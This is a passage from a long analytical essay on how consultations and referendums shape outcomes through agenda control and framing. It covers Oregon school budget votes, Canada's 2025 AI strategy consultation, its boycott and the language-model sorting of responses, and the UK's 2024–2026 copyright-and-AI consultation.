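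Above the threshold, the results fit the simple model badly. Proposals rose by about 1.8 percent for every 10 percent increase in the fallback, whereas in the town they would fall. Ladha and colleagues had allowed for either direction, since the theory doesn't clearly predict one when turnout is uncertain. Another possible explanation is that places that spent heavily on schools in 1916 still had voters who valued schools more. The Oregon data are therefore good evidence that officials gained from the threat of closed schools, but they only weakly support the steady relationship in the table.

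Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. They behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. If they had counted it, they would have seen nearly every district as above the threshold, and officials would have had much less to threaten them with.

Voters rejected the first proposed budget in 42 of the 111 districts. Officials in 19 of these districts then proposed the same amount or slightly more, and only 10 districts cut it by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues cite a study of a Michigan district where an identical proposal lost and then passed, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. Some of the Oregon approvals may therefore reflect a change in who voted, or growing fear that schools would close, more than concessions by officials.

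Later research narrowed the finding. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) found that, among 544 districts in New York State, large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found a similar pattern in Oregon between 1981 and 1986, where large districts used low fallbacks to get more than the median voter wanted. But it also found that these districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. In the 1971 data, districts had added the aid to their spending, so the earlier result about voters who overlooked aid may not hold generally.

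The strongest support came from Oregon's "safety net" law, which from 1987 to 1990 raised districts' fallback to at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat. This is better evidence than the 1971 comparison of districts because it does not depend on whether places with a high base in 1916 differed in other ways.

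Referendums can also restrain officials' spending, especially when voters can accept the consequences of saying no. Feld and Matsusaka studied all 26 Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and found that a typical requirement to put large spending projects to a vote was associated with 19 percent lower spending per person.

### When the order of votes decides

Whoever controls the agenda can gain a different kind of power when there are several votes in a row. Suppose three council members must choose between no AI system, a system with strict rules and a system with loose rules. Carla thinks strict rules would make the system cost more than it saves, so she would rather have no system than one with strict rules.

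| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No system | Strict rules | Loose rules |
| Ben | Strict rules | Loose rules | No system |
| Carla | Loose rules | No system | Strict rules |

Ana and Carla prefer no system to strict rules. Ana and Ben prefer strict rules to loose ones. Ben and Carla prefer loose rules to no system. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

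If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants loose rules starts with a vote between having no system and having strict rules. The members prefer having no system, but then choose loose rules over it. If the chair wants no system instead, saving that option for the final vote makes it win, even though the members' opinions are the same.

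When options differ in two or more respects, such as cost and privacy, there is almost never one that beats or ties with every other in a majority vote. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that without such an option, a person who controls the agenda can find a series of majority votes that leads from any starting point to any result, as long as members vote for the option they prefer each time. The result can be one that everybody likes less than some other available option. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this finding to a much wider range of preferences.

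In practice, agenda setters have less freedom. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) notes that the setter would have to know everyone's preferences, and that reaching an extreme result may take too many votes to be practical. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure also normally includes the status quo in the final vote. The setter can then do no better than choose one proposal that beats the status quo, as an Oregon school superintendent does.

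Members can also look ahead. If Ana sees what the chair is planning, she can vote for strict rules in the first round. Strict rules then beat loose rules, so she gets her second choice instead of her third. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) showed that such foresight, which once looked like a reliable protection, fails under fairly broad conditions if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result and has enough rounds before a deadline.

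### From a binding vote to a consultation

Consultations rarely put options to successive majority votes, so McKelvey's theorem has little direct application to them. The setter model comes closer, but consultations lack its central constraint, which is that voters can reject a proposal. A superintendent who asked for too much lost the vote and had to ask again or accept the fallback. A minister can read a thousand objections to an AI system and still go ahead, and so has no need to stop at 70.

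An open call also has no median voter, because respondents select themselves. A ministry that adjusted its plan to satisfy the middle respondent might move further from what the public wants. The sponsor does not have a monopoly on proposals either. Respondents can write in an alternative, opposition parties can campaign for it, and the sponsor may list several options, as the UK government did with four on copyright and AI.

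Some consultations are more restrictive than the Oregon votes because their forms contain only "how" questions, which give people no way to refuse a proposal. Oregon's voters could always say no, even if it might close their schools. The setter model explains how a proposer gets an unpopular amount past people who have that freedom.

The model becomes useful again when a sponsor cites the result as a mandate. Suppose a representative survey in the town offers only 70 and 10, and a small majority picks 70. The mayor announces that the public supports deployment at 70, although a majority of the same people would choose 45 over 70 if it were offered. The survey was only advisory, but the mayor is now using it as if it had been a vote. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which alternative people were comparing the proposal with, and whether the sponsor could have offered a better one.

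The ministry also benefits when the fallback is existing, unregulated use. Suppose staff and contractors have adopted AI without rules, bringing deployment to 90, and the ministry proposes rules that would cut it to 80. The median voter, who wants 40, prefers 80 to 90, and so does everyone else who wants less than 85. The ministry can truthfully report overwhelming support for its rules, although most supporters want about half as much AI as the rules allow.

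In that situation, a box marked "no" is a poor way to refuse, because rejecting the rules leaves deployment at 90. People who want the technology stopped need a separate answer, such as "no use until Parliament has passed a law", and the sponsor needs the power to carry it out. A sponsor without that power should say so.

The sponsor may also have helped to create the fallback. Oregon's school officials could not change a base that dated from 1916, but a ministry can run an AI pilot for two years before consulting, so that "no change" means keeping the pilot. A consultation document should therefore state what will happen if the proposal goes no further. Otherwise some respondents will reject the proposal because they think this keeps AI out, and others will accept rules they dislike because they think the alternative is no rules.

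## Canada's 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy

In October 2025, the Canadian government asked the public 26 open-ended questions about its national AI strategy. It presented no draft plan, so people had no proposal to accept or reject. They could write that Canada should not adopt AI, but the government did not ask them whether it should.

The government announced the purpose of the strategy before the consultation opened. In a statement on 26 September, the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the strategy would "drive economy-wide adoption and help build the strongest economy in the G7", as Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy* reported. He called the consultation a "national sprint". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, ran it from 1 to 31 October.

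Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from universities, companies, think tanks and non-profits, who wrote 32 reports on the same eight themes as the public questions. ISED's summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), lists the members. The three who covered commercialisation all led companies. The four who covered safety and trust were a dean of engineering, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, a law and business student, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models.

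The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force at first had no member from Canada's Black communities, and that the government hurriedly added one after Black scholars complained. The government first expected the task force's reports within about a month but published them only in February 2026, and it gave the public no extension.

### What the questions took for granted

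None of the 26 questions is a "whether" question. Some concern risks more than growth, and an objection fits more easily under those.

| Theme | Questions | What they take as settled | Where an objection could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | Canada should keep its lead in AI research | Conditions for "ethically grounded" research |
| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | More adoption is better | Barriers to adoption |
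| Commercialisation | 3 | Canada should grow AI companies | Nowhere obvious |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | Canada needs more "AI industrial champions" | Nowhere obvious |
| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | Trust in AI should rise | Risks, regulations and standards |
| Education and skills | 3 | People should learn about AI | AI's "limitations and biases" |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Canada needs more computing capacity | How much capacity it needs |
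| Security | 3 | AI has a place in defence | Emerging security risks |

One adoption question asked for "the key barriers to AI adoption" and how government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake". Calling something a barrier implies that someone should remove it. A nurse who thinks her hospital should not use AI to assess patients could give her reasons here, but the government would receive them as obstacles to overcome.

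Another question asked how Canada would know that it was "meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI", and what the best measures of success were. This treats adoption as success, so a hospital that tried a system, found that it made more mistakes than the staff and dropped it would lower Canada's score, even though it had decided well. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces the questions, each with a bracketed prompt that apparently comes from ISED's form. The prompt for this question suggested metrics to distinguish "experimentation, integration and transformation", a scale with no category for systems that were tested and abandoned.

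The questions on trust gave objectors the most opportunity to express their views. The first was how Canada could build public trust in AI "while addressing the risks". It treated distrust as a problem to solve, and its prompt mentioned education to "foster informed confidence", but respondents could at least describe the risks. The second was what regulations and norms Canada needs, so respondents could propose a ban.

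The Bar Association, which represents lawyers, left all three adoption questions blank. Under the first trust question, it wrote that Canada should be ready to prohibit or pause uses with unacceptable risks, such as live remote biometric surveillance, unless robust safeguards are demonstrably in place. This is a "not until" refusal, yet the same submission proposed a C$250 million fund to help AI companies pay for patents. People who want to keep AI out of one place often want more of it in another, and a form that asks only how to speed up adoption makes it hard for them to say where they don't want it.

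Respondents could not have rejected AI for the whole country the way they might reject a plan to put cameras in a school, because Canadian companies and individuals already used it and no minister could have stopped them all. But the government controlled several smaller decisions. It could have asked whether federal departments should use AI to decide on benefits or visas, whether public money should go to AI companies, or whether Parliament should ban any uses. Another federal consultation, on AI in the public service, evidently collected such answers. Its report, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*, has a section on areas where respondents thought AI should not be used.

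### The open letter and the boycott

In an open letter in October 2025, more than 160 organisations and individuals, among them Amnesty International's Canadian sections and many academics, told the ministers that they would not take part. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) posted the letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The signatories objected to the 30-day deadline, to a task force without human rights or civil liberties representatives, and to a survey with "leading language" and "predetermined framing" that put business interests first. They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, reconstitute the task force and rewrite the survey.

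The signatories said the survey used leading language but did not quote any of its questions, which weakens their argument. The wording of the adoption questions does support the charge. Their evidence on public opinion is less precise. They cited polls in which between half and 85 percent of people in Canada "see AI as a threat", want regulation or worry about AI's effects. These are three different views, and someone who wants regulation may also want the technology.

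They also asked whether to deploy a technology, a question missing from the survey. In their view, the test was whether deploying it was worth the harm to people, the environment or democracy, rather than whether it had any use at all. Some uses would pass and others would fail.

Boycotting the consultation to make this point keeps objections out of the data, because the people most likely to object do not respond. ISED could still report that the consultation was the largest in its history, and Scassa notes that ISED's summary does not mention the controversy. Some critics skipped the questions but still took part, since ISED also accepted free-form submissions by email. OpenMedia's *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission* explains that the digital rights group boycotted what it called "biased questions" but sent in findings from a survey of its own community.

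ISED also received close to 300 papers and letters that did not follow its questions, which made them a natural place for an outright refusal. It summarised only those from businesses, government bodies and non-government organisations, though it acknowledged that private individuals and academics had written too.

Civil society was not unanimous. Another letter, *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, commended the government for its "decisive action" and asked it to make the process more inclusive.

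### The People's Consultation

The boycott's organisers opened a rival consultation on 21 January 2026. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association announced it as a chance to say both whether Canada should adopt AI and how it should govern the technology (CCLA, 2026). Two of the supporters the association quoted wanted people to be able to refuse AI. Most of the others asked for laws, audits or a bigger say for the communities that AI harms.

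Participants could answer suggested questions or write about anything they liked. The organisers also supplied a guide for neighbours or colleagues who wanted to discuss AI together and send in a joint response. According to the organisers' letter to ministers, the consultation ran until 23 March and the open letter had gathered 275 signatories by then. Marita (2026), who had helped with one of the group responses, forwarded the organisers' letter to a public mailing list.

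| | National sprint | People's Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Federal industry department | Civil society groups |
| Open | October 2025 | 21 January to 23 March 2026 |
| Subject | How to adopt, fund, trust and secure AI | Whether and how Canada should adopt AI |
| Form | 26 open questions, or an emailed submission | Optional questions, or any comment |
| Response | Over 11,300 participants | 65 submissions, 12 of them from group discussions |
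| Treatment of answers | Language models sorted them; staff reviewed and summarised | Organisers published them and sent them to ministers |

The rival consultation drew fewer submissions than the letter had signatories, although some submissions were made on behalf of a whole group. It also leaned in the opposite direction from the government's consultation. Its organisers wanted material for a response to "the threats posed by AI", so people who were enthusiastic about the technology were unlikely to feel invited.

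Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) describes a few of the responses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association recommended mandatory human rights assessments for public sector systems. Another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI and described AI as a possible shared public good. A Vancouver parents' group objected that "the public dialogue around AI is driven by its inevitability". Although they were free to reject AI, most of the respondents described in the article asked for rules. The examples are too few to generalise from, but they don't suggest that asking whether to adopt AI attracts large numbers of people who want none.

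### Who answered

The sprint reached far more people than most open calls on AI. It drew about 270 participants per million inhabitants, compared with Australia's 19 submissions per million in 2023. But the 11,300 participants gave only 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each out of a possible 26. Each question drew about 2,500 answers on average.

Alex Kohut, founder of the polling firm North Poll Strategies, told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by CJME, that some people had probably given up because the questionnaire was long and included required open questions. He expected most replies to come from people who worked in the industry and could fill it out during office hours. The low average is consistent with people giving up, though they may also have answered only the themes that interested them.

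Kohut's second point is harder to check. About 83 percent of participants said they were replying as individuals, and 52 percent described themselves as interested Canadians, compared with 19 percent who represented business. Most skipped the other questions about themselves. Of the 3,146 who gave their age, only 120 were under 25. About 8 percent of those who gave a location were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

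ISED's web page on the results, also titled *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists IT, technology and cybersecurity first among the sectors represented, at 35 percent. That is 35 percent of the 1,860 people who named a sector, or about 6 percent of all participants. The page does not give the 1,860 figure, so a reader could easily conclude that a third of all participants worked in technology.

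Neither consultation represents the population as a whole. Polls come closer, and they found the public warier of AI than the government had assumed in its plans. When Kohut's firm asked 1,687 Canadians online in November 2025 to choose, 60 percent preferred a government that was sceptical of AI and tried to prevent harm, and 40 percent preferred one that supported AI for the sake of the economy. In June 2026 the polling organisation Angus Reid found that 70 percent wanted Ottawa to be cautious about adopting AI rather than actively invest in it to streamline public services, according to VOCM's *Survey Shows Canadians Want AI Heavily Regulated* (2026). Neither poll offered the option of keeping AI out of public services, so people who wanted that had to choose the more cautious of two attitudes.

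### How language models sorted the answers

ISED had 64,600 pieces of free text to read. It used a survey tool, SimpleSurvey, to analyse keywords, topics and sentiment, and built a separate "classification pipeline" from four large language models made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the work at several stages, and outside researchers advised on the method, including how to look for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED then drafted its summary from the output, copying some passages directly, and said that this approach had saved months.

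The system had to categorise at least 90 percent of answers successfully. That sounds strict, but it would allow about 6,460 wrongly sorted answers. The errors need not fall evenly, either. Suppose 3 percent of the answers, about 1,940, rejected AI outright and the models filed every one of them under "calls for regulation". If they sorted everything else correctly, they would score 97 percent and pass easily. To rule this out, ISED would have to report the success rate for each category, and the list would need a category for refusal in the first place. (Nothing suggests that ISED's models made this particular mistake. The overall rate simply can't show that they didn't.)

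ISED did not publish enough detail to settle the matter. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost complained that the prompts, classification criteria, thresholds and human review procedure were all unclear. Respondents also could not opt out of having language models process their answers, even if they had written in to object to the technology.

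The summary doesn't count opinions. It reports that "many" warned of an AI bubble, that scepticism "runs deep" and that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread", but a reader cannot tell whether "many" means 300 people or 5,000. It never reports that anyone wanted Canada, or a particular service, to do without AI, though it would be surprising if none of the more than 11,000 people writing freely had said so. It usually recasts doubts immediately as conditions, such as a "cautious, evidence-based approach" or strict regulation.

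The doubts that made it into the summary then became less prominent as ISED condensed it. The chapter on adoption reports that respondents wanted Canada to move beyond pilots to real applications, and that they were widely concerned about premature deployment and overhyped technology. In the conclusion, participants want adoption to move beyond pilots, with ethical standards and clear regulation to prevent risks. The web page recommends a shift "from pilots to real, productivity-focused AI deployment" and, under the same heading, clear regulations and protection for workers. Neither the conclusion nor the web page mentions the concern about deploying AI too early. The omission need not have been deliberate, because a recommendation to act is easier to keep in a shorter text than a warning not to hurry, especially when the text feeds into a strategy for adoption.

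Scassa found the same pattern for regulation. In the body of the summary, respondents call for meaningful regulation, penalties and strict liability laws. In the conclusion, their "general consensus" is that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and literacy programmes. Scassa considered these mostly soft measures without a legal framework around them, and described a "rather convenient consensus" around what the government was probably going to do anyway. The conclusion does mention strict liability once, under security.

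Journalists still found scepticism in the results. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported deep distrust of AI, particularly of chatbots and other generative systems.

### Two attempts to check the summary

Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, tested the government's account of the task force reports. He uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with ISED's version. The experts had argued that Canada was good at research but bad at putting it to use, and some blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions. Some feared that grants shielded firms from the market. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others thought it would slow deployment and hurt Canadian companies. Geist found that ISED had softened these arguments into a list of balanced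 priorities.

Geist's method also has a weakness. A language model asked for disagreements will tend to produce them, and he was comparing one machine-made summary with another. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about the public's answers. It is evidence against the suspicion that ISED toned down only the critics of AI, because much of what Geist found missing came from experts who wanted Canada to adopt AI faster. A summary that smooths over every conflict will omit calls for faster adoption as well as refusals of AI.

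For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit drew up lists of keywords for four themes and used a short program to search all the submissions for them. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of submissions and language about harms in 34.6 percent. By theme, the figures were 35 percent for economic growth, 32 percent for ethical harms, 27 percent for environmental harms and 21 percent for productivity. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

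These figures are more informative than "many", and they suggest that productivity mattered less to respondents than its place in ISED's summary implies. But a keyword count measures what people wrote about, not what they thought of it. "Canada should invest in ethical AI" and "there is no ethical way to invest in AI" contain the same keywords but express opposing views. Someone who wrote "keep it out of my daughter's school" might have used none of the listed words, and would then be counted under neither benefits nor harms. One entry can also count under both, so the two percentages do not describe two separate groups of people.

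The questionnaire also influenced the vocabulary of the answers, because people tend to repeat the words of the question they are answering. Seven questions dealt with commercialisation, champions and investment, and another with research that was "ethically grounded". Even the word "environment" in an answer may not refer to nature, since one question was about Canada's "business enabling environment".

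Neither ISED nor BetaKit reported how many people rejected AI outright, but researchers could estimate the number because ISED released the answers. Geist wrote that ISED had not posted them, but the catalogue record in ISED (2026) dates the dataset to 2 February, the day the summary came out. A researcher could draw 1,000 respondents at random and have two people read all of each respondent's answers, with separate codes for "no AI", "not in this use", "not until a condition is met" and "yes, with rules". If 5 percent of the sample fell into the first group, the true share among all participants would probably be between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent.

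Even that figure would be a minimum, because it would include only people who volunteered a refusal in response to questions about something else. It would miss those who boycotted the sprint or closed the form after seeing the questions.

### From the summary to "AI for All"

The government launched its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. A later discussion paper, ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), lists the strategy's six pillars: protecting Canadians and democracy, AI skills, adoption for shared prosperity, a sovereign AI foundation, scaling Canadian champions, and international partnerships.

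Some of this matches what respondents wanted. Safety was fifth of the eight themes in the consultation, and protection is now the first pillar. Respondents asked for certification and independent audits. The government is developing a Trusted AI Certification programme and spending C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Bills on privacy and social media would add legal duties, including some for chatbots. Respondents also called for strict liability laws for AI, which the paper does not list among its measures.

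The match is weak evidence that the answers changed the strategy. Solomon had announced economy-wide adoption as a goal before anyone replied, and "scaling Canadian champions" was already a heading in the questionnaire. The answers are more likely to have influenced the new prominence of protection, although polls had been pointing the same way. The paper's reason for the protection pillar is that AI "will only deliver on its promise" if Canadians can trust the systems they use, so protection serves adoption, and no pillar represents respondents who doubted the promise itself.

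Attard-Frost found it "difficult to imagine" that the approach to regulation would increase most Canadians' trust, as quoted in Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026).

Solomon's director of communications, Peter Wall, defended the process before the results were out, telling the Canadian Press that public trust was central to the government's approach and that the engagement was "broad and multi-channel". Besides the questionnaire, it included the task force, roundtables, informal discussions, and contact with civil society and labour representatives. It was meant to capture both the public's views and the technical detail that policy requires. This range of channels rebuts the charge that the government relied on one slanted survey, but the complaint about the questions still stands unless someone at the roundtables asked whether to adopt AI.

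The government's better defence is that it published the raw data on the same day as the summary, which suggests it was not trying to bury the public's objections. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office did not explain, but pointed to the summary and the full data file. Scassa, otherwise a critic, praised the immediate release of the answers and the task force reports because it let people challenge the government's account without a long access-to-information request. She thought it should become standard practice.

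### Later questions in Ottawa and Washington

In July 2026 the government opened a consultation on AI transparency that ran until 23 September. Solomon said in the announcement that "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust" (Government of Canada, 2026). The discussion paper covers AI-generated content, chatbots, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf).

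This time the government did ask whether it should intervene, but not whether the technology should be used. The paper states that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes" and that the consultation will inform whether further action is needed. For each of the five areas, it asks whether existing law and practice are enough and, if not, what the government should do. It also asks if there are areas where action would be premature. A company that wants no new rules can therefore say so in reply to a direct question. For a person who wants no AI agents in banking, the closest questions are "Are you concerned about the use of AI agents?" and one about when it is most important to know that an agent is in use.

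Much of this is reasonable because the subject is transparency. A consultation on that subject need not ask whether AI should be used at all. The questions also make it as easy to say that existing rules are too weak as to say that they are sufficient.

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a narrower request, asking the public to identify federal laws, regulations and procedures that unnecessarily hinder the development, deployment or adoption of AI. A hospital supplier could name a rule that delayed its product, but a patient who thought the same rule too lax had no question to answer and could at most argue that the hindrance was necessary. Canada's question about barriers to adoption was just as one-sided, but it was one of 26, and Canada also asked, in its questions on trust, which rules the country still needed.

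## The UK consultation on copyright and AI training, 2024 to 2026

The British government held a consultation on copyright and AI training from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It stated which plan it preferred, listed three alternatives and asked people to choose. Only 3 percent chose the government's plan. In Canada's consultation ten months later, by contrast, people who objected to the government's plans had to put their objection under a question about something else.

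Companies train AI models by copying huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles, often without asking or paying the rights holders. Rights holders call this infringement, while some developers argue that copyright exceptions already allow it, or that UK law does not apply because they copy the works abroad.

### Four options and a declared favourite

The UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out four options. Two would create a copyright exception allowing people to copy protected works without permission for data mining. Data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and it includes training AI.

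The UK government published the results twice. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covered just over 11,500 responses but gave percentages only for the 10,112 submitted through the online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) added the preferences that officials could find in about 1,400 emails.

| Option | What developers could do | Government's view when it asked | Online form | With emails |
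|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Copy with permission, or under existing narrow exceptions whose reach is in dispute | Rejected | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Licences in all cases | Copy only with an express licence, even if they train abroad and sell in the UK | Not preferred | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Copy without permission for any purpose | Not preferred | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Copy anything they can lawfully access, unless the right holder has opted out | Preferred | 3% | 3% |

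Another 1.5 percent of online respondents named no preference.

In the consultation's foreword, ministers wrote, "This status quo cannot continue." Officials at the Intellectual Property Office explained in an annex, *Summary assessment of options*, that the government had already "rejected" the option of no change but would still seek views on it. They fully assessed only the opt-out plan, and rated its overall effect as positive although they could not yet quantify the costs or benefits.

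The government asked about an option it had already rejected, which is hard to reconcile with the official principle that departments should not consult on matters they have settled. But doing so helped respondents, because it kept the option on the form.

The government also promised to use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which suggests a question about how to carry out the plan rather than whether to. But it wrote in the same paper that it had not settled on the precise nature of any intervention. The questions reflect both positions. The first was whether people agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet the government's objectives, and the second was which option they preferred and why. The next nine all concerned the opt-out plan, including whether people supported it, what a developer should do when someone has opted out, and whether opt-outs should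 be machine-readable. An opponent could reject the plan in the first three answers, but then had to decide whether to answer the remaining questions about how it should work.

### Why the steering failed

A survey researcher would have expected this form to favour option 3. It opened by asking for agreement, which can draw people towards a yes, as in Schuman and Presser's questions about crime. It also tied the first question to objectives chosen by the government, including that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright". An illustrator who rejected that objective and strongly opposed option 3 could still have honestly answered that option 3 was the best way to meet it.

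Describing the current law as untenable also helped the government's plan, since a proposer gains when the fallback looks bad, as Oregon's school officials did. The government gave its plan the appeal of a middle answer by presenting it as a balance between a strict option that would drive AI developers away and a broad exception that would leave creators unpaid.

But these effects are strongest among people who have hardly thought about a subject, and most respondents here had been thinking about this one for months. They were writers, musicians, photographers, publishers and record labels, many of whom believed that developers had already taken their work. Trade bodies had also told them what was at stake. The British Copyright Council, whose members represent more than 500,000 creators and performers, called the preferred approach "ineffective, unworkable and damaging". The government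 may even have made the campaign easier by announcing its preference, because opponents knew which option to attack.

Organisations and individuals also circulated ready-made answers. The UK government counted more than 3,000 responses that followed a template, just under a third of the total. Many individuals used the same template to warn that an opt-out would harm small creators most because they were the least likely to use it.

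Template responses inflate a count, but they do not explain this result. If 3,300 of the online responses were templates and all of them chose licences, licences would still have had about 82 percent of the rest. A template response is also the view of the person who chose to send it, even if somebody else wrote the words.

The list of options mattered more. If the government had acted on its own doubts and offered only the two exceptions, with and without an opt-out, right holders who responded would have had to choose the one with an opt-out. The government could then have reported that more than nine in ten respondents supported its plan.

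Leaving out only option 1 would probably not have saved the plan. Most of option 1's supporters could have rejected the proposed exception by choosing option 0, which also requires permission for copying unless an existing exception applies.

### What supporters of licensing wanted

Options 1 to 3 could each combine a change to copyright law with measures on transparency, technical tools or licensing. In the consultation paper, the government explicitly included transparency in option 3 but did not mention it in describing option 1, though the IPO noted in the annex that transparency rules could accompany either. A novelist who wanted to know whether a company had used her books might therefore have concluded that she could find out only if she accepted the opt-out.

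Few people made that trade-off, partly because the government also asked about transparency separately, which let them support it and reject the rest of the package. More than 90 percent of those who answered agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material.

The packages blurred the line between options 0 and 1. According to the UK government, many supporters of option 1 were content with current copyright law but wanted it enforced, mainly by making developers disclose what they had used. Few asked for tighter limits on the existing exceptions.

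Comparing the emails with the online responses suggests how much the form contributed to the split. Online, support for licences exceeded support for no change by more than twelve to one. The emails were roughly level, adding about 430 responses for licences and 440 for no change. Rounding makes each email figure uncertain by about 100, and the people who sent emails may have differed from those who used the form. Still, online respondents chose their own heading, while an official chose one for each email, and a response such as "enforce the law we have" could reasonably go under either heading.

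The 88 percent is therefore strong evidence that respondents rejected the exception, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a stricter copyright law. A firmer finding is that 95 percent of online respondents, or 91 percent with the emails included, chose option 0 or 1 and so wanted developers to still need permission.

### What the list left out

The most obvious gap was the lack of an option that kept the present law but added compulsory disclosure and better enforcement, the combination many supporters of option 1 described. The UK government acknowledged that it had asked no specific questions about enforcing current law against unlicensed data mining.

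Other respondents wanted a much narrower exception than either on the list. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested reforms that would support the advancement of knowledge rather than "look-alike essays". The BioIndustry Association, which represents life science companies, argued that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as to read it. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed requiring licences and transparency when a product reaches the market, but not during research and development. The government called a focused exception of this general kind the most popular alternative, but gave no figure for its support.

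A smaller group preferred a levy, under which developers could use any work they had lawful access to and would pay into a fund for creators. A centre at Bournemouth University argued that this would spare developers the cost of negotiating licences while still rewarding human creativity. India's government has proposed something similar. The difficulty is setting a payment that both sides consider fair.

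The consultation paper also obscured a choice within option 2 by grouping Singapore's exception with American "fair use", under which courts decide case by case whether copying without permission is fair. Some right holders who opposed any exception still preferred fair use to an opt-out, because they expected American judges to interpret it narrowly. BILETA, an association of academics in law and technology, favoured option 2 and complained that the government had not explained why it did not back a fair use approach.

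The government reported that many responses were strongly negative about the development of AI in general. Under option 1, a songwriter could refuse to license her own songs, but no option would have stopped companies from building song generators with music by people who agreed to license it. Leaving out such an option was defensible in a consultation about copyright, which exists to let owners decide for themselves. However, the 88 percent figure is therefore not evidence that the public approves of AI trained on licensed work.

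Many alternatives reached the final report, although people in the survey experiments rarely volunteered an answer that was not on the list. The government had asked opponents of its plan what other approach they proposed, and had asked separately about research exceptions and the purpose of a model. The respondents who used these questions to propose alternatives were mostly universities, trade bodies and companies, with staff who could draft them. An individual illustrator was more likely to choose from the four listed options.

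The UK government had also promised that humans would read every response without help from AI, whereas Canada's government used language models to sort responses. The IPO assembled about 80 policy officials and analysts, who recorded the themes and the positive or negative sentiment in the answers to each question. By looking at which themes occurred together, they could find support for combinations of policies "even where they were not directly consulted on".

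*Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, 2025) gives the answers of the Open Future Foundation, one of about 300 online respondents who preferred option 3. The box for people who opposed the exception and wanted another approach did not apply to the foundation, but it contains "n/a" followed by a paragraph on how opt-outs should work, which belongs under a later question. A program that counted every filled box as a counter-proposal would have misclassified this supporter of the exception as an opponent.

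The officials could have published how often each combination occurred. Without those counts, an outsider cannot tell whether the focused exception had 50 supporters or 1,000, or how many people wanted disclosure with no other change. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* covers the costs of the four original options but not of any alternatives that respondents suggested.

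### Whose views the figures represent

The government rightly cautioned in December 2025 that the distribution of preferences "partly reflects" the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. A songwriter had a more immediate reason to respond than a hospital that might one day use an AI tool. The count also gave submissions from the British Copyright Council and the technology companies' trade bodies the same weight as one from a single photographer.

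Most respondents from the technology sector, including AI developers, preferred either option 2, a broad exception, or option 3, an exception with an opt-out for right holders. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British companies, argued for option 2. Google backed a modified version of option 3, and techUK, a trade association, reported that some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" for keeping the UK competitive. Several developers feared that so many right holders would opt out that the exception would be of little use.

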